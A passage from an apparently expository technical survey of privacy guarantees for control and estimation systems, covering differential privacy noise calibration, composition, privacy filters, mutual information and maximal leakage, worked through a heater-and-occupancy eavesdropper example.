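| 3 | 20 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

*Differential Privacy for Markov Chain State Trajectories* (Benvenuti and Hale, 2026) gives 0.1 to 10 as the typical range of ε. At ε = 10, the guarantee barely limits what an eavesdropper can infer.

The inequalities also limit an eavesdropper who fears one mistake more than the other. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) state in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that a test with false-alarm probability α has a detection probability of at most e^ε · α + δ. For example, if ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.05, a burglar who accepts a 5% chance of mistaking an occupied house for an empty one can recognise at most 15% of empty houses.

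### How much noise a trajectory needs

For a signal, the private input is the whole trajectory, x_1 to x_T. In *Error Bounds and Guidelines for Privacy Calibration in Differentially Private Kalman Filtering*, Yazdani and Hale (2019) call two trajectories adjacent if the distance between them, the square root of the sum of their squared differences at each step, is at most B. If B is 1 degree, two trajectories are adjacent if they differ by 1 degree in a single hour, or by a tenth of a degree in each of 100 hours.

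The sensitivity Δ is the largest distance between the outputs of two adjacent trajectories. A thermometer that reports the temperature itself has sensitivity B. If the sensor reports a linear function Cx, the sensitivity is at most B times the largest factor by which C can stretch a vector.

The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each output. Le Ny and Pappas prove that this is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

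σ ≥ Δ/(2ε) · (K + √(K² + 2ε))

where K is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. To see where this comes from, consider two inputs whose outputs lie Δ apart. The logarithm of the probability ratio at a random output is itself normally distributed, with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and standard deviation Δ/σ. It exceeds ε exactly when a standard normal variable exceeds εσ/Δ − Δ/(2σ). Setting this threshold equal to K makes the probability δ, and solving the resulting quadratic equation for σ gives the formula.

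In an example with ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.05, Le Ny and Pappas state that the noise must be about 2.65 times the sensitivity. Their arithmetic is right. K is 1.645, so K + √(K² + 2ε) = 1.645 + √(2.706 + 1.386) = 3.668, and dividing by 2ε = 1.386 gives 2.646.

However, the formula overestimates the noise needed, because it counts toward δ the whole probability of outputs whose probability ratio exceeds e^ε, while the definition counts only the excess over e^ε times the other probability. An exact calculation shows that noise of 2.65Δ achieves δ of about 0.007, and that 1.67Δ would be enough for δ = 0.05.

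With σ = 2.65B, an eavesdropper can identify which of two equally likely trajectories exactly B apart occurred at most 57.5% of the time. The best test picks the trajectory closer to the observations. It fails only when the noise along the line between the trajectories carries the observations past the midpoint, B/2 away, so it is right with probability Φ(0.5/2.65), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The definition of differential privacy alone would allow 68.3%.

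Dong and colleagues propose that a mechanism has Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ if telling adjacent inputs apart is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1, from a single draw. Noise of 2.65B gives μ = 0.38. For two equally likely inputs, the best guess is right with probability at most Φ(μ/2).

### Why later processing cannot help

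Applying a function g to the released output M(x) preserves differential privacy with the same ε and δ, a property called post-processing. The result g(M(x)) falls in a set S exactly when M(x) falls in the set of outputs that g maps into S, and the definition already covers that set. If the processing also uses random numbers drawn independently of the private input, the inequality holds for each possible draw, so it holds on average.

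An eavesdropper's calculations are processing of this kind, so the limits on tests hold even for an eavesdropper with unlimited computation, provided the noise is exact and truly random.

Post-processing also protects actions. If a controller sees only noisy measurements, its commands are a function of them and have the same privacy guarantee. *A Distributionally Robust Optimal Control Approach for Differentially Private Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses this to design the feedback without further privacy loss. This works only if the controller does not use the private input again. Suppose a thermostat sends noisy readings to its manufacturer but runs the heater from the exact ones. The noise protects the readings in the manufacturer's log, but a neighbour across the street still sees the heater respond to the true temperature.

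### What the radius leaves out

Two constant trajectories might differ by B at every step, such as a room kept at 20 degrees and one kept at 21, with B = 1 degree. After 100 steps the distance between them is √(100 · B²) = 10B. With the same noise of 2.65B on every reading, the best test is right with probability Φ(5/2.65) = 97%. The eavesdropper only has to average the 100 readings, because their mean has noise of 0.265 degrees and the midpoint between the two temperatures is half a degree from each.

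The guarantee covers only trajectories within B of each other, so this does not contradict the theorem. A chain of adjacent trajectories extends the guarantee to more distant ones, but at ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.05 each link doubles the allowed probability ratio, and the accumulated δ passes 1 at the fifth link. The guarantee therefore gives no protection for trajectories 10B apart.

The gap matters because many private states barely change, and an eavesdropper can use that. Yazdani and Hale study an eavesdropper who runs a Kalman filter. Suppose a room's temperature drifts at random by about 0.1 degrees per step, and the owner chooses B = 1 degree and adds noise of 2.65 degrees to each reading. In the long run the filter tracks the temperature to within about half a degree, a fifth of the noise on any single reading. They also derive simple limits on the filter's error in predicting the next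 state. In this example the limits are wide, putting the typical error between 0.14 and 2.65 degrees when the exact value is 0.52.

One remedy is to use a larger radius. To protect a constant difference of B over 100 steps, the owner must set the radius at 10B and add noise of 26.5B to every reading. The required noise grows with the square root of the duration.

Another remedy is to draw the noise once and then move it forward in time by the same equations as the state. If the next state is an exact function of the present one, the whole trajectory depends only on its starting point. *Differential Privacy on Affine Manifolds* (2026) uses this mechanism and counts as adjacent only trajectories that the system can produce. For a temperature that never changes, the mechanism adds the same random number to all 100 readings. Averaging the readings does not remove the noise, so the eavesdropper's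 success stays at 57.5%. The weakness is that the theorem assumes exact dynamics. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops by 2 degrees, the released readings also drop by exactly 2 degrees.

The companion paper *Differentially Private Kalman Filtering* (Le Ny and Pappas, 2012) uses a model of how each participant's state evolves to make the published estimate more accurate, and the privacy guarantee holds even if that model is wrong. Choosing B is still a modelling problem, though, because a sensible choice depends on how long the secret lasts.

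### Repeated looks and a running budget

Composition describes how privacy guarantees combine when an eavesdropper sees several releases about the same private state. If each release has fresh, independent noise, the probabilities multiply, so their ratios multiply and the values of ε add. In general, k releases that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private, even if the eavesdropper chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

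An eavesdropper observes the heater three times while occupancy stays the same, and each observation independently matches occupancy with probability 75%. The best guess follows the majority and is right with probability 0.75³ + 3 · 0.75² · 0.25 = 84.4%. Adding the ε values of the three observations gives 3 ln 3, which limits the likelihood ratio to 27 and would allow a success rate of 96.4%. The ratio reaches 27 only when all three observations agree, which happens 44% of the time. Otherwise it is 3, the same as after one observation.

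Kairouz and colleagues found the exact rule, under which the combined release satisfies several guarantees at once, where a smaller ε comes with a larger δ. For the three looks, these include ε = 3 ln 3 with δ = 0, and ε = ln 3 with δ = 24/64 = 0.375. Substituting the second pair into the limit on tests gives (3 + 0.375)/4 = 84.4%, which is the true success rate.

Adding up the ε of each release becomes very pessimistic over many looks. At ε = 0.1, 100 releases add up to ε = 10. An older theorem by Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan, which Kairouz and colleagues improve on, lowers this to 5.9 if δ may rise by 0.00001. Both figures still allow a nearly certain guess. But a heater with ε = 0.1 matches occupancy only 52.5% of the time, and a majority vote over 100 independent looks is right about 69% of the time. Dong and colleagues prove that the combined effect of many small releases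 approaches the Gaussian picture. Here μ is about 1, and Φ(μ/2) = Φ(0.5) is also about 69%.

The parameter δ also accumulates. If the sensor that publishes the exact state 5% of the time is read 100 times, the chance that at least one reading reveals the exact state is 99.4%.

A controller that runs for years may need to track its privacy loss, the logarithm of the probability ratio so far. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) compares procedures for doing this. A privacy filter decides before each release whether to allow it, so that the whole record up to the stopping point satisfies a fixed (ε, δ) guarantee. An odometer reports a running upper limit on the privacy loss but never stops a release. With probability at least 1 − δ, its limit must hold at all times.

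Taylor and colleagues study how much such a procedure gains from watching the process unfold. In one constructed example, each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting a mechanism that would reveal the data outright. A filter that sees which mechanism comes next can stop just before the bad one, and it allows at least 631 releases on average, after discarding the longest runs, which have total probability δ = 10⁻⁹. A filter that must fix its stopping rule in advance allows at most 1.001 releases. In another example, with ε = 1, a filter that also sees the released outputs allows at least 415 releases, while one that sees only the mechanisms allows at most 1.54. These processes were built to separate the filters as far as possible, so ordinary systems may show much smaller gains. Odometers show similar gaps. In one construction, the peak excess over the true loss averages at most 2 for an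 odometer that sees the outputs, however long the process runs. For an odometer that sees only the mechanisms, the excess grows with the square root of the number of releases.

Using the outputs to decide when to stop is risky. Taylor and colleagues prove that no deterministic filter that uses only the loss so far and the mechanisms still to come can be both safe for every process and minimally useful. One example is the sensor that publishes either a blank or the exact state. A blank is equally likely whatever the state, so after a blank the loss is still zero and the mechanisms still to come are the same. A filter that allowed the first reading must then allow the next one, and so on until the sensor publishes the state. A filter can avoid this problem by counting the rounds or randomising the decision to stop.

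These results concern databases, where stopping means no longer answering queries. A heater is always either on or off, so the equivalent for its controller is to switch to a schedule that ignores the private state, and someone in the house will notice the change.

### Where to put the noise

A designer can add noise to the measurement, to the controller's internal state or to the action. Noise on the measurement protects everything computed from it, and nobody has to trust the controller with exact data. Noise on the action protects only against people who see the action, but it may disturb the result less.

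Le Ny and Pappas compare adding noise to each user's signal with adding it to the output, in a system that sums the signals of n users and publishes the average of that sum over the last l periods. If every user adds noise of variance σ², the published figure has an error variance of σ²n/l, because the n users' errors add up and averaging over time shrinks them. Noise added only at the output needs variance σ² for the same privacy guarantee, because averaging cannot increase the distance between two trajectories. Output noise is therefore more accurate exactly when there are more users than periods. With 50 households and an average over 10 hourly periods, it cuts the error variance to a fifth. For a single house with the same average, adding noise to the measurement instead cuts the error variance to a tenth.

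Kawano and Cao apply this reasoning to controller design. The gain γ of a stable linear controller, also called its H-infinity norm, is the most it can magnify a signal, measured as the size of the whole action sequence divided by the size of the whole input sequence. Two input sequences within B of each other produce actions within γB. If the controller's starting state is public, the actions need γ times as much noise as the inputs would. For a small electricity grid, Kawano and Cao design a controller with γ = 0.365, so at ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.05, noise of 0.97B on the actions is enough, whereas the inputs would need 2.65B.

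If the noise is scaled in proportion to the controller's gain, lowering the gain does not make the state harder to infer. A heater that responds half as strongly to temperature needs half as much noise to leave the eavesdropper with the same odds. The room then receives a smaller random disturbance, but the controller corrects errors less strongly, and both effects enter the control cost.

With independent noise on each action, an eavesdropper who sees more actions can average away more of the noise, because the starting state influences many of them. Kawano and Cao show that if the noise enters at the starting state and the inputs instead, the privacy guarantee depends on neither the controller nor the duration. Suitably correlated noise on the actions has the same effect. The guarantee is independent of duration only when a fixed radius limits the distance between two whole trajectories,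 so it does not help with two constant inputs whose distance keeps growing.

Their grid example shows how easily the radius can be too small to cover the secret. Two users share a direct-current network, and the aim is to prevent one user from inferring, from the commands sent to their own equipment, that the other has changed their consumption. The change shifts the current by 4 amperes, but the worked figures use a radius of 1, so the stated ε and δ do not cover the change that the controller is supposed to hide.

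Other private quantities may need noise too. In *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), each agent adds noise to its target trajectory as well as its state, with its own choice of radius. According to *Optimal Real-Time Fusion of Time-Series Data Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2026), most mechanisms for dynamical systems assume linear equations and Gaussian disturbances, and the best private estimators and controllers for general nonlinear systems are still largely unknown.

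### Publishing a route as it happens

Adding normally distributed noise makes no sense for a state such as "on Main Street". Benvenuti and Hale study Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and publish a randomised trajectory step by step as the true one unfolds. They give each transition a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. The distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them, which is also the most likely path. Two trajectories are adjacent if the distances between their states, summed over all steps, add up to at most ρ. For example, if ρ = ln 10, or about 2.3, two routes are adjacent when they differ at only one moment and their states at that moment are joined by a link that drivers take with probability 1 in 10.

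At each step, the mechanism goes in random order through the road segments that a driver could reach from the last published one, and publishes the first one it accepts. It accepts a segment with probability e^(−εd/(2ρ)), where d is how much farther that segment is from the true position than the closest reachable segment is, so it always accepts the closest. If two true positions are a distance d_t apart at step t, the probabilities of publishing any given segment differ by a factor of at most e^(εd_t/ρ). For adjacent trajectories the d_t add up to at most ρ, so the product of these factors is at most e^ε.

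Every published route can be driven. In a model of Gainesville, Florida, with 43 road segments and ε = 1, the published position was more than 5 units from the true one at some point in 6% of simulated runs, compared with 39% for an earlier mechanism that ignores the transition probabilities. At distances above 5, the most likely path from the published segment to the true one has a probability below 1 in 148. Benvenuti and Hale also report that their published routes contain far fewer unlikely turns, with up to 80% less entropy per step at ε = 3. At that setting, though, a test to distinguish two adjacent routes could be right 95% of the time.

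The radius again limits what the guarantee covers. This distance is a sum, so it grows in proportion to time. Two drivers who stay one 1-in-10 link apart for ten steps are ten times the radius apart, so at ε = 1 the ratio can reach e^10.

By post-processing, the instructions from a navigation service that receives only the published route are as private as the route itself, but the car may not be where the instructions assume. Benvenuti and Hale leave to future work the trajectories that a controller produces, which contain both states and actions.

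### Private reinforcement learning protects training records

Many papers on "differentially private reinforcement learning" give a different guarantee. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) considers a learner that serves users one after another and improves its policy from their data. Two inputs are adjacent if they differ in one user's record. The guarantee, joint differential privacy, covers everything the other users and an outside adversary can see, except the actions the learner sends to the user whose record differs.

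The guarantee excludes a user's own actions because a treatment has to depend on the patient's own condition. He explains that if a user's actions could hardly vary with their own data, the learner might never approach the best policy's performance. The proof first shows that all public information is differentially private with respect to each user. Each user's actions depend only on this public information, that user's own record and independent random numbers, so by post-processing they reveal little about any other user.

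The eavesdropper in this field watches exactly these exempted actions. Suppose a manufacturer trains a thermostat on data from 10,000 homes with a very small ε, and the policy turns the heater on if and only if someone is home. Anyone who sees whether the heater is on then knows whether someone is home, even though nobody can tell from the policy whether that home was in the training data. Conversely, adding noise to one home's readings while the policy runs does not protect the people whose records were used without noise to train it.

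The loss due to privacy also differs between many users and a single house. He proves that for large numbers of users, this loss grows more slowly than the established bound on the learner's loss without privacy. Noise added to statistics about many people matters less as their number grows. A single house is hiding only its own state and has no other people's data to average with.

He's definition of a record is nevertheless useful for controllers. In a feedback loop, noise in one action changes the later states, so two trajectories can diverge just because the random draws differed. Le Ny and Pappas, and Kawano and Cao, compare two input sequences fixed in advance. Under He's definition, a user's record instead specifies the state with which that user would respond to each possible history of actions. Whether two records are adjacent is therefore fixed before the loop starts and does not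 depend on the noise.

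## Where the guarantees agree and disagree

The same controller can look safe by one measure and leaky by another. When "home" and "away" are equally likely, the heater that matches occupancy with probability q = 0.75 has ε = ln 3, a mutual information of 0.189 bits, and a maximal leakage of 0.585 bits.

With ε = ln 3, one look at the heater multiplies or divides the eavesdropper's odds of "home" by at most 3, whatever the eavesdropper believed beforehand. Mutual information is an average that depends on the household's habits. Maximal leakage limits how much a look at the heater can improve the chance of guessing occupancy, or any other secret that affects the heater only through occupancy, such as which room a person is in. A leakage of 0.585 bits means that the look multiplies this chance by at most 2^0.585 = 1.5.

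Since ln 3 nats is 1.585 bits, the heater's three scores are 0.189, 0.585 and 1.585 bits. When differential privacy covers every pair of states, the scores always come in this order, although two of them can be equal.

### Differential privacy limits mutual information

Suppose that a release Y is differentially private with δ = 0 and that any two states are adjacent. The overall probability P(y) is an average of P(y | x′) over the states x′, and each of these is at least e^(−ε) · P(y | x). So P(y | x)/P(y) is at most e^ε. Mutual information is the average logarithm of this ratio:

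I(X; Y) = Σ P(x) P(y | x) log₂ [P(y | x)/P(y)] ≤ 1.443ε bits

The bound holds for any starting probabilities, but it is loose. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, give a sharper one, which simplifies to ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) nats. For small ε this is about ε²/2, so halving ε cuts the bound to about a quarter. For the heater it gives 0.79 bits, the same as the bound based on Kullback–Leibler divergence.

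A small mutual information, however, does not imply a small ε. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) shows this with two constructions, one of which relies on a rare state. Suppose a house is empty 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year, and the heater is on exactly when someone is home. The mutual information is only 0.011 bits because an eavesdropper is already almost certain that someone is home. But no finite ε holds, because a burglar who sees that the heater is off knows the house is empty.

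In the other construction, no state is rare. One person is equally likely to be in any of a building's 100 rooms, and a security system switches on a decoy lamp in one of the other 99, chosen at random. Anyone who sees the lamp can rule out one room, and so gains 0.0145 bits. Again no finite ε holds, because the lamp never lights the occupied room. Alvim and colleagues consider this kind of failure apparently harmless, which seems right. An unlimited ε can therefore accompany either a disastrous leak or a negligible one.

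Averages are most misleading when a release usually reveals nothing but occasionally reveals everything. Suppose a door controller holds a random 20-bit access code, and a fault makes its status signal show the code 1% of the time and a blank otherwise. The mutual information is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 bits, from which Fano's inequality correctly implies that an eavesdropper can name the code at most about 1.6% of the time. The true figure is 1%, up from about one in a million without the signal.

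A different fault could leak the same 0.2 bits by always showing one binary digit, which matches the first binary digit of the code 75.7% of the time. This multiplies the chance of guessing the whole code by only 1.5, compared with about 10,000 for the fault that occasionally displays the full code.

### A mutual information constraint equivalent to differential privacy

Cuff and Yu close this gap by changing what the information is conditioned on and which distributions count. They consider a database with entries X_1 to X_n, such as whether someone was home in each hour of a day, and call two databases adjacent if they differ in one entry. Their constraint is

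I(X_i; Y | X_−i) ≤ ε nats, for every entry i and every joint distribution of X_1, …, X_n

where X_−i means all the entries except X_i. The conditioning describes an eavesdropper who already knows every hour but one. Because the limit must hold for every distribution, a designer can't rely on a state being rare. The heater in the house that is almost never empty fails the test, since it would leak a full bit if the house were empty half the time.

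This implies differential privacy. Let S be any set of outputs, with probability p under one database and p′ under an adjacent one. The constraint must hold when each database has probability ½. The other entries are then fixed, so the constraint limits the ordinary mutual information between the release and the entry that differs. By the data-processing inequality, it also limits the mutual information between that entry and whether the release falls in S. By Pinsker's inequality, this information is at least (p − p′)²/2 nats. So p and p′ differ by at most √(2ε), which is differential privacy with a multiplicative parameter of 0 and an additive parameter of √(2ε). For the heater, this bound is 0.51, close to the true difference of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

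The reverse implication holds only if the entries or the outputs have a limited number of possible values. The door controller's fault leaks 0.01 bits for each bit of the code, so a longer code leaks more information with the same δ = 0.01. A 20-bit code leaks 0.2 bits, while Cuff and Yu's general formula gives an upper limit of 0.56 bits. "Equivalent" therefore means that a strict enough limit of either kind guarantees any desired limit of the other kind, but the same number does not give the same protection in both.

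### Maximal leakage and its guessing game

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines maximal leakage through a guessing game. An eavesdropper sees the release Y and tries to guess a secret W, which may be the private state X or something connected to it partly by chance, as a password is connected to the rhythm of typing. W must have a finite number of possible values and affect Y only through X. The eavesdropper can check the guess, for example by trying the password, and the designer doesn't know which W the eavesdropper wants. Maximal leakage is therefore the logarithm of the largest factor, over all possible W, by which seeing Y raises the chance of a correct guess.

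Although the game allows infinitely many secrets, the answer has a short formula:

L(X → Y) = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x)

The maximum is over all states with positive probability. For the heater, the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. The proof that no secret does better starts with a single output y. The probability that y occurs and the best guess is right is the largest value, over w, of Σ_x P(x) P(w | x) P(y | x). Replacing P(y | x) with its maximum over x cannot lower this value, and gives that maximum times the chance of a correct blind guess. Summing over the outputs then gives the formula as an upper bound.

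A secret reaches the limit if it divides the states into equally likely pieces. Suppose someone is home 90% of the time and, when home, is equally likely to be in any of nine rooms. Seeing the heater doesn't help an eavesdropper guess whether the person is home. But there are ten equally likely answers to where the person is, the nine rooms and "out", so a blind guess is right 10% of the time. Guessing a room when the heater is on and "out" when it is off raises this to 15%. This is why the leakage stays at 0.585 bits however often the household is home, as long as both states are possible.

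Issa and colleagues find that the formula for maximal leakage does not change if the eavesdropper may choose the secret after seeing the release, make several guesses or need only an approximate answer. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, let the reward be any non-negative function of the probability the eavesdropper assigned to the true answer. Maximal leakage still limits the factor by which the release raises the expected reward.

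Maximal leakage also limits the absolute increase in the chance of guessing a secret. If a release has a maximal leakage of L bits, that increase is at most 1 − 2^(−L) for any secret. For the heater, this limit is about 33 percentage points, and the largest actual increase is 25 percentage points.

The formula also shows that maximal leakage is at most ε, in the same units. Each maximum is at most e^ε times the output's probability in any one fixed state, and these probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is at most e^ε. The gap between the two measures grows with repeated observation. Three independent observations of the heater, while occupancy stays the same, have a maximal leakage of 0.755 bits, and no number of observations can take it above 1 bit because there are only two states. In contrast, ε is 3 ln 3 for three observations and keeps growing with each further one.

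Mutual information can even rank two releases in the wrong order. Issa and colleagues discuss an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, given here for a random 64-bit key. One release shows the whole key if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise shows a constant. The other always shows the key's first nine bits. The first release has lower mutual information with the key, 8.17 bits against 9, but it lets an eavesdropper guess the key correctly at least one time in eight, compared with once in 2^55 for the second. Maximal leakage ranks them correctly, at 61 bits for the first and 9 bits for the second.

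### Leakage from a single output

Maximal leakage is still an average over outputs. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two releases about a secret with three equally likely values. One points to the true value two-thirds of the time and to each of the others a sixth of the time. The other has an output that appears a sixth of the time and reveals the value completely. Both have a maximal leakage of exactly 1 bit.

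They therefore play the guessing game separately for each output. Their eavesdropper has unlimited computing power and knows the joint distribution of the state, the secret and the release. Pointwise maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which one particular output y raises the chance of guessing any secret, and it equals

ℓ(X → y) = log₂ max_x P(x | y)/P(x)

Suppose someone is home 90% of the time and the heater is on 70% of the time. When an eavesdropper sees the heater on, the probability of "home" rises from 90% to 96.4%, a factor of 1.07. When the heater is off, the probability of "away" rises from 10% to 25%, a factor of 2.5, or 1.32 bits. The average factor is 0.7 × 1.07 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.5, and its logarithm is the maximal leakage.

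| Release | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) | Leakage of the worst output (bits) | Smallest ε with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, q = 0.75, home 50% of the time | 0.189 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 1.10 |
| Same heater, home 90% of the time | 0.070 | 0.585 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Heater that always matches, house empty 0.1% of the time | 0.011 | 1 | 9.97 | none |
| Decoy lamp in one of 99 empty rooms | 0.0145 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 | none |
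| First digit of a 20-bit code, right 75.7% of the time | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| Whole 20-bit code, shown 1% of the time | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20 | none |

The surprising output leaks more when the household is more predictable. As the share of time at home approaches 100%, the factor for "off" approaches 3, the heater's probability ratio. Issa and colleagues proved the general result that the largest pointwise leakage, over all outputs and all starting probabilities, equals the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. This logarithm is ε if every pair of states is adjacent.

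A designer can limit the leakage of every output, or allow it to exceed the limit with probability δ. Saeidian and colleagues show that the second kind of guarantee can fail when outputs are merged, even though merging leaves the eavesdropper knowing less. In their example, the secret has four equally likely values. Two outputs reveal it completely, each appearing a twelfth of the time, and two others leak only 0.26 bits, so a limit of 0.26 bits holds five-sixths of the time. If each revealing output is merged with one of the others, both merged outputs leak 0.42 bits and the limit never holds. To avoid this, they define a stricter version that applies the limit to every output of probability at least δ that anyone could construct by processing the release.

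### Odds and beliefs

Differential privacy limits how far an eavesdropper's odds can move, but it doesn't limit how sure the eavesdropper ends up. With a prior of 90%, seeing the heater on makes the eavesdropper 96.4% sure that someone is home. With a prior of 1%, the same observation raises the probability to just 2.9%. In general, an eavesdropper who starts with probability p ends with at most

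e^ε · p / (1 − p + e^ε · p)

Suppose the owner wants nobody to be more than 95% sure that someone is home. If an eavesdropper starts out 90% sure, the odds may grow from 9 to 1 to at most 19 to 1, so the heater may match occupancy no more than about 68% of the time. No value of ε can bring the limit below 90%, since the eavesdropper was already that sure before observing the heater. The designer can therefore choose ε without a model of the household, but needs one to work out how sure an eavesdropper could become.

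Side information doesn't always help an eavesdropper learn more from a release. In one of Saeidian and colleagues' examples, an output leaks 0.26 bits to someone with no side information. The same output leaks 0.15 bits to someone who knows a related variable is 0 and 0.32 bits to someone who knows it is 1.

### Correlated data

Cuff and Yu's conditional constraint protects against an eavesdropper who knows every entry but one, and someone who knows less may learn more. Suppose a thermostat's manufacturer publishes the fraction of the last 100 days on which someone was home at noon, plus noise from the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential, with scale 0.1. One day changes the fraction by 0.01, so the release is differentially private with ε = 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. If someone was equally likely to be home or away at noon on a given day, this seems to limit an eavesdropper's best guess about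 that day to being right 52.5% of the time.

But the resident may have the same routine every day, in which case the true fraction is either 0 or 1. An eavesdropper who picks whichever is nearer to the published number is right 99.7% of the time, and then knows where the resident was on all 100 days. This household's leak counts as zero under Cuff and Yu's constraint, because someone who knows 99 of the days can already work out the last one. The same weakness let an eavesdropper average 100 noisy temperature readings.

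Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised the problem of correlated entries in 2011, using the example of a medical database in which one patient's record matches those of many others. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) shows that a release is ε-differentially private, with δ = 0, exactly when its pointwise leakage about each entry is at most ε for every distribution with independent entries. If the entries are correlated, the release can leak almost as much about one entry as publishing that entry would, however small ε is.

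The strictest remedy, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala call free-lunch privacy, treats every pair of databases as adjacent. For the 100 days, this would require noise with a scale of 10, which would hide a fraction between 0 and 1. They proved that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a release that protects privacy under every possible distribution barely helps distinguish one database from another.

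Their later framework, Pufferfish, lets the designer list the pairs of secrets to protect and the distributions considered plausible. For each pair and each distribution, knowing which secret is true may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. If all the listed distributions treat days as independent, noise of scale 0.1 is enough. If one of them has a fixed daily routine, the scale has to be 10 again. The guarantee covers only the listed pairs and distributions, so for a controller the list must describe how the private state persists over time.

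### What an eavesdropper knows from elsewhere

Outside knowledge can turn an otherwise harmless release into a disclosure. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor illustrate this with the radio host Terry Gross. Suppose her exact height is secret, and an eavesdropper knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing that average height reveals hers to the eavesdropper, even if she is not in the data.

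A general result proved in 2010 is that, under certain assumptions, for any useful release there is some prior knowledge that would let an observer learn a secret from it. The proof relies on a useful answer being one that people couldn't have predicted. The answer therefore contains randomness, which can serve as an encryption key much like the key in Shannon's ciphers. Suppose an eavesdropper already holds a copy of the secret, encrypted with a key computed from the answer. The eavesdropper can't read the copy until the answer is released, and can then decrypt it.

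Differential privacy guarantees less. It limits only what a release reveals as a result of including a person's data, so it doesn't prevent a release from revealing Gross's height, since that happens whether or not she took part.

This theorem does not apply to the heater, because it assumes that the release makes the useful answer nearly certain, and with q = 0.75 the heater's actions never do. Even if an eavesdropper knows that the resident visits a clinic whenever the house is empty, watching the heater can raise their odds of a clinic visit by at most a factor of 3. In exchange for this protection, the heater is wrong a quarter of the time.

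Saeidian and colleagues (2023) give a different answer. They separate features of the data by how predictable they are, measured by min-entropy, the logarithm of one over the probability of the most likely value. A feature with low min-entropy, such as the average height in a large population, describes the population, and someone who knew the true distribution could predict it, so they do not count its release as a breach. A feature with high min-entropy is specific to the particular case and should stay secret.

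Their theorem is that if the pointwise leakage of every output is at most ℓ and a feature's min-entropy exceeds ℓ, the release never makes the feature's value certain. After any output, the probability of each value is at most 2^ℓ times the likeliest value's probability before the output, and this bound is below 1 when the min-entropy exceeds ℓ. So an eavesdropper who knows the true distribution never becomes certain. The same holds for an eavesdropper with wrong beliefs who considers the same states possible, because an output makes a value certain only if that output is impossible under every other value.

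The guarantee rules out only certainty, so an eavesdropper's 99% confidence doesn't count as disclosure. It also doesn't cover occupancy in the house where someone is home 90% of the time, because the min-entropy of occupancy there is 0.15 bits and the heater's worst output leaks 1.32 bits.

On the other hand, the approach allows some exact answers that differential privacy forbids. Saeidian and colleagues discuss releasing whether a count in a database exceeds a threshold. Suppose that each of 200 homes is occupied independently with a probability between 30% and 70%, and that an energy company states truthfully whether more than 20 are occupied. The answer "yes" leaks almost nothing, because everyone expected it. "No" would leak more than 33 bits, but its probability is below one in ten billion. A designer who accepts a tiny δ can publish the answer without noise, but one who wants the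 leakage limit to hold for every output must still reject this release.

### Estimators for an eavesdropper who knows the prior

*Design of Privacy-Preserving Estimators Under Prior Information Exposure* (October 2026) uses pointwise maximal leakage to design an estimator. In its main example, an energy provider receives an estimate of the current in a power line, and the secret is the household's consumption. The eavesdropper knows the system's equations and the long-run distribution of the secret. The leakage of the published value must stay below a limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

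For a single normally distributed secret with variance σ², a limit of ε nats and δ = 0.05, this requirement means that the variance left after the release must be at least

σ² · e^(3.84 − 2ε)

This resembles the minimum error σ² · e^(−2I) implied by a mutual information of I nats, but is 47 times as large for the same number of nats because the limit must hold for 95% of published values instead of on average. If the secret is the published quantity itself, the formula is also a lower bound on the estimator's error, however the designer chooses its gain and noise.

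The paper tests its theory on a state that keeps 80% of its value at each step and receives a random disturbance of variance 1, with sensor noise of the same variance. The state's variance is 2.78, and the Kalman filter estimates it with an error variance of 0.58. The Kalman estimate leaks more than 3.9 bits in 5% of releases. Any estimator that lowers this figure to 3.5 bits has an error variance of at least 1.01. Adding noise of variance 0.54 to the Kalman estimate meets the 3.5-bit limit, but the paper's general condition requires a variance of 1.00 because it counts only part of the randomness already in the estimate.

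For larger systems, the paper's method sets the estimator's gain and the noise together by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Every solution satisfies the privacy limit and gives an upper bound on the estimation error. The method adds equal noise to every component of the published estimate, including components that reveal little about the secret, so it may reduce accuracy more than necessary.

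Pointwise maximal leakage also has a weakness when the distributions are normal. With δ = 0.05, its limit is at least 2.77 bits for any release that depends on the secret at all, however much noise the release contains. Suppose a room's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the published reading has noise of 200 degrees. The mutual information is 0.00007 bits. About one reading in twenty is at least 400 degrees from the average, and such a reading multiplies the probability that the room is that hot or cold by more than 7. That probability was practically zero and remains so, but the measure counts the factor of 7 as a leak of almost 3 bits.

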